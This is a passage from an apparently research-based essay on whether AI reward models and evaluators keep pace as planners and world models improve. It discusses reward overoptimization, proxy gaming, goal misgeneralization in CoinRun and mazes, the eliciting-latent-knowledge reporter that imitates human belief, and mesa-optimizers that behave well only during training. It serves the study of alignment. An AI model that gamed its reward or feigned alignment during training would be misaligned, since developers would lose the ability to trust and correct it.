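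*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for models trained against rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The test questions came from outside the training distribution, where the damage was largest.

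#### How much the amount of feedback matters

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made the proxy more robust, but they had no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

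So once K exceeds about log M, further optimization can't help. To double the useful K, a developer has to square the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, K is close to log n, so the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the benefit grows far more slowly.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0 per cent, which barely distinguishes the two fits. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

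The theory behind the formula treats the values of different answers as independent, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about an answer that nobody compared. An evaluator with a rich world model might capture why people prefer some answers, which would break this assumption. But the proxies in the experiment started as pretrained language models, which already contain a great deal of general knowledge, and their peak scores still followed the slow curve, so that knowledge did not remove the need for more comparisons.

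#### How common the decline is

More recent work also makes the decline look less inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem, which they call the inevitability of reward hacking, allows true reward to follow four patterns under its conditions: rising throughout, rising then falling, falling then rising, or falling throughout.

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at the best of two and was 5.9 percentage points lower at the best of 32. With three others, the share fell as soon as there were two answers to choose from, and at the best of 32 it was down by 7.6 to 17.1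 points.

With only 32 answers to choose from, the 59 combinations without a fault at the top might show one in a longer search. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, one type of heavy-tailed error produced no decline within 512 options, even though their theorem guarantees one eventually. Still, the results for 32 answers suggest that reward models often work well when selecting among a modest number of answers, and that the trouble depends heavily on the task.

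To find a fault among the top-scoring options, someone has to check their true quality, because the scores alone don't give a reliable warning. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors, but they caution that error and true value are probably not independent in practice. Gui and colleagues' data support that caution, because the spread of the highest scores was no better than guesswork at predicting where a limit on n would help. One of the models Kwa and colleagues examined was a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, and a Starling model of that size was among those that made code worse.

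Another of Gui and colleagues' tests shows how sensitive an evaluator can be to unfamiliar input. A reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it received both problem and answer, the correctness of its top-scoring answer didn't reliably decline as the number of candidates grew. With only the answer, correctness peaked at the best of four and was 6 points lower at the best of 256. The reliable decline disappeared when the researchers masked the problem but kept the usual conversation format, so much of the decline may have come from the unusual format rather than the missing problem.

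### From a worse answer to a catastrophe

A decline of 6 or even 22 points is much less severe than the disasters that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how a fixed evaluator could cause such disasters. Their agent knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximizes a proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

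Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. One has an untrained network for a controller, so it falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random function of its camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people value. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of these two robots. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, which resembles the hump in Gao and colleagues' curves.

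The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing and the present world is worth much more. Someone who thinks a powerful optimizer with a roughly correct goal would usually produce a decent outcome will reject this assumption. The second is that, given the designers' true preferences, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment, so what the agent discovers about its surroundings gives it no further information about what the proxy should reward. This is a mathematical form of the premise that the evaluator does not improve. An evaluator that changed with a shared world model could violate this second assumption, in which case the theorem would no longer apply, though that would not make the system safe.

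### Innate drives and growing knowledge

The best-known example of a fixed evaluator with an improving planner is the human species. Byrnes thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to be a good comparison, so in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he invents a designer called Ev. She builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on their genes, including through relatives. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. Injury causes pain, and a detector on the tongue makes sweet food rewarding, especially when they are hungry. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, where it works well even though none of her humans has heard of genetic fitness.

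Ev then goes away and returns in 2025. The drives have changed little, but human knowledge has grown enormously, and people have used it to make ice cream, video games and fentanyl, which stimulate the old drives more directly than anything in her test environment did. People have also started to use appetite-suppressing drugs and hormonal contraception to alter parts of her design that they dislike. Sweetness was a proxy for nourishing food, and a far better planner found options that were sweet but not nourishing.

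Some writers think Ev has little reason to complain. Kaj Sotala points out that people still have the drives she installed and still act on them. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, as Byrnes summarises them, argue that humans have not departed so far from reproduction. They grant that most people are nowhere near maximizing their genetic fitness and that birth rates in most countries are well below replacement. But the species has not died out, most people still want children and many have them, and humanity may one day spread through the universe. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional and readers can give her any goal they like, so nothing in her design settles whether she would be delighted or appalled if future medicine replaced DNA with some other molecule. He wants AI developers to notice that she would be surprised.

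Byrnes's answer is fair, but showing that the designer would be surprised is weaker than showing that the designer failed. The human record so far could resemble the calculation with a thousand options, where the designer still gets more of what it wanted even as the gap between that and what the evaluator rewards keeps growing. There are about eight billion people, vastly more than when Ev left. Falling birth rates might be the start of a decline, or they might not last. Cannell and Grace's reply therefore counts against the claim that a fixed evaluator must already have ruined things for its designer, but much less against the claim that the designer couldn't have predicted the result.

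Human values also go beyond a fixed set of drives. Byrnes says he has no wish to take cocaine, although it would strongly stimulate his reward system. Someone who takes a drug to reduce their appetite is overruling an innate drive in favour of health, a concept they had to learn. So people have an evaluator that partly grows with their world model. This protects them from some of the traps that better planning creates, but it doesn't particularly protect Ev's goal, since people also use learned concepts when they decide to have fewer children. Ev was also absent for 100,000 years, and Byrnes agrees that developers who supervised an AI closely would be in a different position.

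### Evaluators that are exact

Search can't exploit some fixed evaluators. Byrnes gives the examples of the built-in simulator AlphaZero used to learn chess, which applies the rules and detects checkmate, and Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal mathematical proof follows. Both judge a narrow range of things, and neither has to improve as the search does. A planner that examines a billion chess games still won't find one that the simulator wrongly counts as a win. In the calculation above, this amounts to setting the error to zero, so the best of a thousand options is worth its full score of 3.24. The argument therefore applies only when the fixed evaluator is also a proxy.

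However, an evaluator is exact only about a particular question. The rules of chess determine who won, but they are a poor guide to whether a parent's game with a six-year-old went well. Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but if a mathematician mistranslated the original problem, a powerful search may return a valid proof that doesn't answer it. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The tests may measure exactly whether the code passes them, but they are only a proxy for whether the grid keeps working safely. Byrnes names law, military strategy and running a business among the fields where no perfect judge exists.

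AlphaZero also has a learned evaluator, its value head, whose estimates contain errors that search could exploit. But every training game ends in a result determined by the rules, and those results help correct the estimates. A taxi firm has no such rule for whether a trip was good. Its evaluator can improve only if passengers or engineers supply more judgements, or if it makes better use of the car's existing model of the road.

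## Whether an evaluator improves when its world model does

Defenders of shared systems hope that an evaluator can improve without new judgements, because the world model it relies on is improving anyway. A taxi firm can't make its car avoid schools at closing time if the car can't represent schools or closing times. Defenders argue that any goal worth having refers to concepts like these, and that a better world model supplies more accurate ones. The same improvements in the world model would then help both skills and values generalize.

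In the calculation with a thousand options, the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a better world model halves that figure while the planner goes from comparing ten options to comparing a thousand. The winner's score then averages 3.62 and its true value averages 2.90, a gap of 0.72. The gap was 1.09 with ten options and the original evaluator, so the winner's score is now closer to its true value even though the planner compares a hundred times as many options.

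The evaluator doesn't need to improve that much. An error of 0.63 keeps the gap at 1.09 with a thousand options, and an error of 0.5 keeps it there with a million, because the best score rises only slowly as the number of options grows. All of this assumes normally distributed errors. Halving the ordinary errors doesn't prevent rare glitches, and the evaluator will pick an option because of a glitch about as often as before.

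### Why judging might be the easy part

Millidge expects values to generalize further than skills, for several reasons. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small head, sometimes a single layer, to a capable network, and they put far less effort into it than into the network. Judging also tends to be easier than doing. For example, checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. Finally, people often write about their values, so a language model that learns to predict human text should come to understand those values well.

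The small head is weaker evidence than it seems. It can be small because the network beneath it does most of the computation, and developers commonly train that network too when they make a reward model. The comparison with proofs overlooks that people often disagree about which of two answers is better, whereas a proof is either valid or not. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of 63 to 67 per cent between human judges of summaries and chatbot answers. Unlike a child, who has its own wants, an AI system has to learn what somebody else wants. Millidge's point about text seems the strongest of these, but it concerns the information a network has learned, and the evaluator still has to use that information.

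Critics of the evolution analogy offer another reason for optimism. Each generation grows up in the present, and its brains keep learning from the rewards and surprises they meet there, so people today are not like ancient humans moved to a new environment. A modern taste for video games comes from new training, and is little evidence of how a trained evaluator behaves when conditions change afterwards. This is a good objection to using evolution as evidence about AI systems that have stopped learning, but it is less reassuring about systems that keep learning. Human values grew with human knowledge and still moved away from Ev's goal, because the feedback that shaped them was never about genetic fitness.

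The same critics expect alignment methods to keep working through most advances in capability. If developers find a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, for example, reinforcement learning from human feedback should work on the new models much as it did on the old ones, and ordinary engineering should fix whatever breaks. The critics make an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. Their argument is plausible, but a method can keep working when a particular evaluator doesn't. A developer who applies the old method to a new network has to train a new evaluator, which requires labels. The exception also applies to a scoring head that reads a network's features, because it depends on the network's internal structure.

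### What a network knows and what its score reflects

A sceptic can accept that a better world model makes it possible to specify a goal closer to what people want, and still doubt that anyone will manage to do it. Some defenders largely concede this. They say the improvement is automatic only if the system already has a procedure for finding the right concepts in its world model, and they regard finding those concepts as the core of the alignment problem.

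Researchers can test whether a network contains a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's features as input. If a probe can predict from the taxi's features which routes residents would object to, those features contain the information, even if the taxi's own score doesn't use it.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied a related problem with pairs of language models. A small model labels examples, with mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. The question is whether the larger model merely copies its teacher or uses its own better understanding to work out what the teacher was trying to label. Researchers measure this by the performance gap recovered:

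$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

A later study, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), reports that the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks but rarely more than 20 per cent when they learned to be reward models. If an evaluator automatically benefited from the knowledge in its network, we would expect to see the benefit here. The larger models could reach the ceiling, so they were capable of better judgements than their teachers, but training on imperfect labels mostly failed to bring those judgements out.

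*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that a larger model trained on weak labels performed better if it had first learned to generate the text of the comparison data. It also recovered more of the gap between its weak supervisor and the ceiling model, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. The paper's hypothesis was that this training would help by making the relevant concepts more prominent in the network. A change to the representations can therefore improve an evaluator without better labels, though the evaluator still depends on its labels.

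More recent theory supports this. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification tasks. The teacher's error on new cases is one of the main limits, and the student can lose accuracy if it trains too hard on the teacher's labels. They also extend a more hopeful result for tasks where the model predicts a quantity, showing that under certain conditions the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

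### When the scoring head goes stale

The main technical objection to the case for shared systems is that improving the world model can make the evaluator worse. The evaluator's scoring head assigns weights to the world model's features, and those weights make sense only while each feature keeps its meaning.

Suppose the taxi's shared layers give the head two numbers for every road. The first is the speed a car could reach if the road were empty, and the second is how much children near the road slow the traffic. The head has learned from passengers' ratings to add the first number and subtract twice the second. The firm then retrains the shared layers to forecast traffic better. A car's actual speed is more useful for forecasting than the slowdown, so the retrained layers give the actual speed as the second number instead. The slowdown can still be calculated by subtracting the second number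 from the first, but the head still subtracts twice the second number, which is now the actual speed.

| | Ring road | Road past the school |
|---|---|---|
| Old features: empty-road speed, slowdown | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Score from the old head (weights 1 and −2) | 2 | −1 |
| New features: empty-road speed, actual speed | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Score from the old head (weights 1 and −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Score from a refitted head (weights −1 and 2) | 2 | −1 |

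The taxi used to prefer the ring road and now prefers the road past the school. Its forecasts are better, and its features still contain everything the old ranking needed. The correct new weights happen to be the exact opposite of the old ones. More generally, if retraining multiplies the feature vector h by an invertible matrix A, the old weights w have to change as follows to keep every score the same:

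$$w'=(A^{-1})^{\top}w,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad w'^{\top}(Ah)=w^{\top}h$$

The example proves that a reversal can happen but doesn't show how often. Small updates will usually shift the features less than in the example, and large updates may change them in ways that no matrix can describe.

Defenders reply that the firm doesn't have to keep the head fixed. It can train the head jointly with the shared layers, as DeepMind does with MuZero, so that the head adjusts whenever the features change, or it can refit the head after each update. How much work this takes depends on what the firm wants the repair to achieve.

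To keep the old judgements, the firm can run stored trips through both versions of the network and fit the new head to the old head's scores. This takes computing time but no new ratings. The new head will then also reproduce the old head's mistakes. If the firm fits it to the stored ratings instead, the evaluator may improve. For example, the old network may not have distinguished schools from offices, so some low ratings looked like noise. Once the network distinguishes them, the head can learn something about schools from the same ratings.

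Neither repair shows what passengers think of routes unlike any they have rated. A better planner will find more of these routes, and the firm needs new value labels for them. Because a model can overoptimize against an old reward model, Wu and colleagues similarly advise that developers should ideally collect fresh preference data periodically. Joint training keeps the head matched to the features, but the firm still needs new labels because the head learns what is good from whatever feedback the firm supplies.

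### From easy problems to hard ones

An evaluator that draws on general knowledge should be able to judge some cases that its labels never covered. In an early test, Sun, Yu and colleagues (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, 2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from levels 1 to 3 on a five-level scale of difficulty, then had them judge solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. For these experiments, they built on the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model with extra training in mathematics.

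The evaluators did generalize to the hard problems. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and weighted each solution's vote by its reward score. This beat a simple majority vote, and by a wider margin on the hard problems. The smaller evaluator even improved the larger model's results.

They found the same on programming problems, using models built on Code Llama, a language model for writing programs. A 34-billion-parameter reward model trained only on introductory problems picked the program it scored highest out of 16. Compared with a single sample, this raised the share of fully correct programs from 21 to 30 per cent on introductory problems, from 3.3 to 10.7 per cent on interview-level problems, and from 0 to 3 per cent on competition problems. Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do, which supports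 Millidge.

The results from reinforcement learning are less impressive. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy with two sets of training data. "All problems" means the model also practised on hard problems, where its only reward came from the evaluator trained on easy problems.

| Training data and method | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
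| PRM800K, PPO on all problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, PPO on all problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| MetaMath, iterative DPO on easy problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| MetaMath, iterative DPO on all problems | 49.6% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came on easy problems. The test contained about 260 hard ones, so the rise from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent on those amounts to roughly three more correct answers. With DPO, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, training on easy problems alone did just as well as the best run that trained on all problems. Adding hard problems in the DPO runs left the model less accurate on hard problems than it was before any reinforcement learning. The evaluator trained on easy problems was clearly useful for choosing among solutions to hard problems, but using it to train the model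 on those problems added little.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training question-answering models on easy questions closed 70 to 100 per cent of the gap between models with no training on the task and models trained on hard questions. The benefit may start to shrink when the hard questions are far harder than the easy ones. The study also couldn't rule out that the models had memorized some of the answers.

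Mathematics is a favourable case for the evaluator, because a correct answer means the same thing at level 5 as at level 1. Moral and practical questions can be hard because interests conflict. A route may be quick for the passenger, noisy for residents and slightly risky for cyclists, and labels from cases without such conflicts don't determine how to weigh these effects.

### From one language to another

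Wu and colleagues trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve a language model's outputs in another. This should work if the underlying network represents a sentence's meaning regardless of its language. They tested the method on summarization in six languages and open-ended conversation in three, using models that could already process all of these languages.

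Transferring the reward model between languages worked fairly well. In the best cases, human judges preferred the improved answers to those of a model trained only on example answers more than 70 per cent of the time. For summaries, Wu and colleagues tried best-of-n on all 30 pairings of different languages, with another language model as judge, and the improved summaries won 58.8 per cent of comparisons on average. When the researchers instead translated the preference data into the target language and trained a new reward model on it, the figure was 57.5 per cent.

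The transferred reward models were less successful at judging individual answers. They were usually only modestly more accurate than simple baselines, and for conversation some did worse than a rule based on length alone. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this inaccuracy to how often human judges disagree. An evaluator can thus be quite inaccurate and still improve a planner's choices, as in the calculation with normal errors.

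A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns superficial preferences for certain words, which a language model can exploit when it writes in that language but rarely finds when it writes in another. Their evidence is slight. Word choice explained 65 per cent of the variation in reward models' scores for text in their own language, and 63 per cent for text in another. If this explanation is right, some difference between planner and evaluator can be useful.

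Their method assumes that a good answer in English is still good in Spanish, and they expect it to work less well on questions where cultures differ. Like the mathematics experiment, this one mainly tests whether an evaluator can recognize a familiar standard in unfamiliar material.

### What happens when the base model improves

A more direct test is to keep the value labels the same and start from a better network. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report results that allow this comparison. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They trained reward models on the same two preference datasets but started from different language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. Both come in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

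| What the reward model has to do | Llama Instruct, 8B → 70B | Tulu, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spot factual errors | 74.3 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 80.8 |
| Recognize correct mathematics | 61.7 → 69.9 | 57.9 → 67.8 |
| Treat equally good answers alike and rank them above wrong ones | 76.4 → 88.3 | 60.6 → 83.1 |
| Check precise instructions | 44.4 → 41.9 | 38.8 → 36.9 |
| Prefer answers that stay on the question | 90.7 → 86.5 | 88.9 → 77.8 |
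| Judge when to refuse a harmful request | 89.6 → 88.4 | 89.8 → 86.9 |
| Average | 72.8 → 76.1 | 68.2 → 72.2 |

On average, the better network made a better evaluator without any new labels, as the case for shared systems predicts. But the gains came in judging facts and mathematics and, most of all, in handling questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Greater knowledge probably helps with all of these. Both larger reward models scored slightly lower on refusing harmful requests, the part of the benchmark closest to values. Better tuning might remove these small drops, since Malik and colleagues tried fewer training settings at the larger size. Even so, the figures give no evidence that judgement about harm improved along with knowledge.

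They also report that a base model's particular strengths carry over to the reward models built on it. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematics better than those built on either of the 70-billion-parameter models. Among reward models built on Tulu 8B at successive stages of its training, average scores barely changed, but the safety score fell from 89.8 to about 86.

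### Evaluators and planners from the same line

A reward model can also be good in general but unhelpful to a particular planner. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model, an early 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

Nine reasonably accurate reward models came from the Tulu line and had trained on the same kinds of prompts as the language model. They raised its average to between 59.5 and 60.7, almost regardless of their own benchmark scores, which ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Three reward models based on Llama Instruct had higher benchmark scores, from 69.4 to 72.9, and were better at picking the best of 16 answers, but with PPO they raised the language model's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

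Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and diverged only in later training, so in this case a shared origin was not enough. Even within the Tulu line, two reward models trained on different prompts gave results of 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues don't establish why the match matters so much. A closely related reward model may stay accurate for longer as PPO changes what the language model writes. They had only three Llama-based reward models, but the gap remained when they changed how strongly PPO held the language model to its starting behaviour.

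They recommend that developers copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the finished model. This fits the claim that alignment methods carry over to new systems, but that claim offers only limited reassurance, because the trained evaluators here did not transfer even though the method did.

An evaluator closely related to the model it judges may also favor that model's answers. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or a closely related model, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect persisted when they compared reward models trained on the same preference data.

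### Values that come with the base model

An evaluator built on a pretrained network inherits the network's biases as well as its knowledge. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Google's Gemma, recording the reward each gave to every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

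Christian and colleagues found that this was part of a pattern. They used word lists from psychology for agency, which covers individual achievement and ability, and communion, which covers relationships with others. Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma reward models did. When the prompts asked for the worst thing instead, these differences reversed. The effect was medium-sized, and they found the same split in the pretrained language models, before any training on human preferences.

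To compare two language models directly, they treated the difference between them as if it were a reward. If p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to a word, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

One study compared every available size of Gemma 2 with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, making 21 pairs. In every pair, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" as a word that distinguished Llama from Gemma, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger. This is some evidence against the idea that a good world model brings good values with it, since one might then expect larger models to agree more. But the measure gives more weight to probable words, so the gap can also widen just because larger models concentrate their answers on fewer words.

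Preference data can reduce the difference between reward models built on different language models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models under identical conditions. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. More data shrank it further, but it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely overcome it. Even with that much data, both still differed from reward models based on Qwen. Two reward models from another research group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

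Neither love nor freedom is a wrong answer, and one-word replies are a narrow test of values. Both networks surely represent both concepts well, but they differ in how much each concept counts towards the score. Most preference data consist of ordinary requests and answers, which seldom force a choice between the two, so training puts little pressure on whatever balance the base model had.

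## Whether the evaluator attaches to the intended concept

Training data can also leave unclear which concept an evaluator uses to score. Suppose the taxi firm wants its cars to prefer safe routes, and passengers mark ten thousand trips as safe or unsafe. The car's shared layers may represent how likely a crash is on each road. They may also represent how nervous a passenger will feel there, because that helps to predict the marks. On most trips, crash risk and nervousness are either both high or both low. A scoring head that relies on nervousness will therefore match the marks about as well as one that relies on crash risk, so the firm can't tell the two heads apart by checking them against those trips.

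The world model in this example contains the intended concept, and may represent it very accurately. The labels rule out concepts that disagree with them, but don't distinguish between two concepts that both fit them. Langosco and colleagues expect training to settle on whichever is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it uses features that are simpler for the network, or because it provides feedback more often than the intended goal.

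### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes the best-known version of the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture doesn't change. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but the video it forecasts looks normal. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's features and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can supply correct answers only for cases that people can work out.

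Two different reporters would fit those answers. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead the person, which is when the developers most need the truth and can't provide a correct label. An evaluator can go wrong in the same way, by scoring whether the diamond looks safe when the developers wanted it to score whether the diamond is safe.

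Mistakes in the labels make the wrong concept fit better than the right one. Suppose passengers misjudge 200 of the ten thousand trips because they can't see round a blind bend. An evaluator that tracks crash risk perfectly will disagree with those 200 labels. One that predicts passengers' opinions could agree with all ten thousand, so further training to reduce the error favours the evaluator that predicts opinions.

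A better world model may increase the danger. A small network may be unable to predict which bends will fool a passenger, so it has to rely on something about the road. A larger one can represent both the road and the passenger's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complex reporters, in the hope that the translator is simpler than the simulator. Their counterexample is that a translator has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, so it may become more complex as the predictor does, while the simulator still has to imitate the same people. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so the counterexample shows that the penalty could favor the simulator, but not how often it would.

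### Building a goal in or pointing to it

How much an evaluator gains from a growing world model also depends on how training has stored the goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, considers trained systems that themselves search for good options. Training could build the intended goal directly into such a system, or the system could learn about the goal as part of its world model, and training could adjust the system's objective to point to that knowledge.

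In the taxi, a built-in goal might be a fixed penalty for using roads with the warning signs and speed bumps that usually mark a school road. If the city takes the signs down, the penalty stops working, however well the car knows where the schools are. A goal that points to a concept in the world model would be to avoid any road that residents don't want cars to use. The world model supplies the list of those roads, so the list improves as the world model does. Defenders of shared systems should want this arrangement.

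But the goal may point to a neighbouring concept, such as the roads that residents complain about. The difference hardly matters while the world model is crude, but a better model lets the car predict complaints more accurately. The car learns which residents never complain and starts to send its traffic down their streets. The evaluator has then become worse by the firm's standard, even though it has improved by its own. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a system with some other goal could use its knowledge of the training objective to behave well only during training.

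There is good reason to think that a rich world model makes it easier to attach the evaluator to the intended concept. As some defenders point out, learning a million concepts takes an enormous amount of data, but picking one of them can take only about 20 yes-or-no answers, since each answer can halve the list and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. However, each answer has to be correct and separate the remaining candidates. Ten thousand trips on which crash risk and nervousness agree don't help to choose between them. In the vault, the cases that would separate the candidates are the ones that people get wrong.

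### What a precise proxy costs

The earlier calculation with a thousand options shows the difference between measuring the right thing badly and measuring the wrong thing well. Suppose the evaluator scores a proxy P, which like true value U has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the two have a correlation of 0.3. If the evaluator makes no errors about P, then

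$$E[U \mid P=p]=0.3\,p$$

The best of a thousand options scores 3.24 on average, so its average true value is 0.97. The table compares this with the other cases. In the table, "error" means an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.

| What the evaluator measures | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| True value, without error | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| True value, with error | 4.58 | 2.29 |
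| The proxy, with error | 4.58 | 0.69 |
| The proxy, without error | 3.24 | 0.97 |

Sharper representations can remove the proxy evaluator's error, which raises its result from 0.69 to 0.97, but greater accuracy can't raise it further. With a flawless proxy evaluator, a planner would have to compare about 50 trillion options to match the 2.29 that the noisy evaluator of true value gets from a thousand. Even this estimate favors the proxy, because it assumes that the correlation still holds among the most extreme options, where the taxi that looks for non-stop roads finds its motorway loops.

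Averaging doesn't help either. Combining several evaluators partly cancels their errors if those errors are independent, but if all the firm's evaluators track the same proxy, their average tracks it too, only more precisely. Correctly labeled cases where the proxy and the intended concept differ would help, because they would change the correlation between the two.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how much such cases can matter. They used PPO to train networks to play video games adapted from Procgen, normally on 100,000 generated levels. In CoinRun, an agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which was exactly the reward the designers intended. But during training the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, so a policy of heading right earned just as much as a policy of heading for the coin.

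To test how strongly the agents learned the proxy, they trained several agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of the levels for each. Randomizing 2 per cent of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents much more likely to pursue the coin, and larger shares helped more. The reward for touching the coin was the same in every level, so the randomized levels added only examples in which the coin and the end of the level were in different places.

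Even without such examples, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it, which would still have run into it occasionally. So the coin may have attracted them slightly, though other explanations are possible.

A little variety in training helped less in the researchers' maze experiments. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right-hand corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. In CoinRun, the randomly placed coins could be anywhere in the level, while the cheese stayed near the corner. That may be why placing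 the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of CoinRun levels helped so much more.

In another maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This was goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but success if they wanted it to seek yellow things. Its training didn't favour either concept, so the network's own bias towards colour determined which one it followed.

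In these mazes and in CoinRun, the proxies matched the reward perfectly, or nearly so, during training. In the game of keys and chests, the agent instead learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting a key nearly always led to a reward. The researchers then reversed the proportions, which made half the keys useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

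The researchers also used scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid to check that their formal definition can distinguish a misplaced goal from a lack of skill. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route.

### Two heads on one trunk

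The CoinRun experiment bears directly on shared representations, because the actor and the critic learned different proxies despite having access to the same features. According to the paper's appendix, both were small networks on top of a shared trunk of layers.

To measure what the critic valued, Langosco and colleagues first compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

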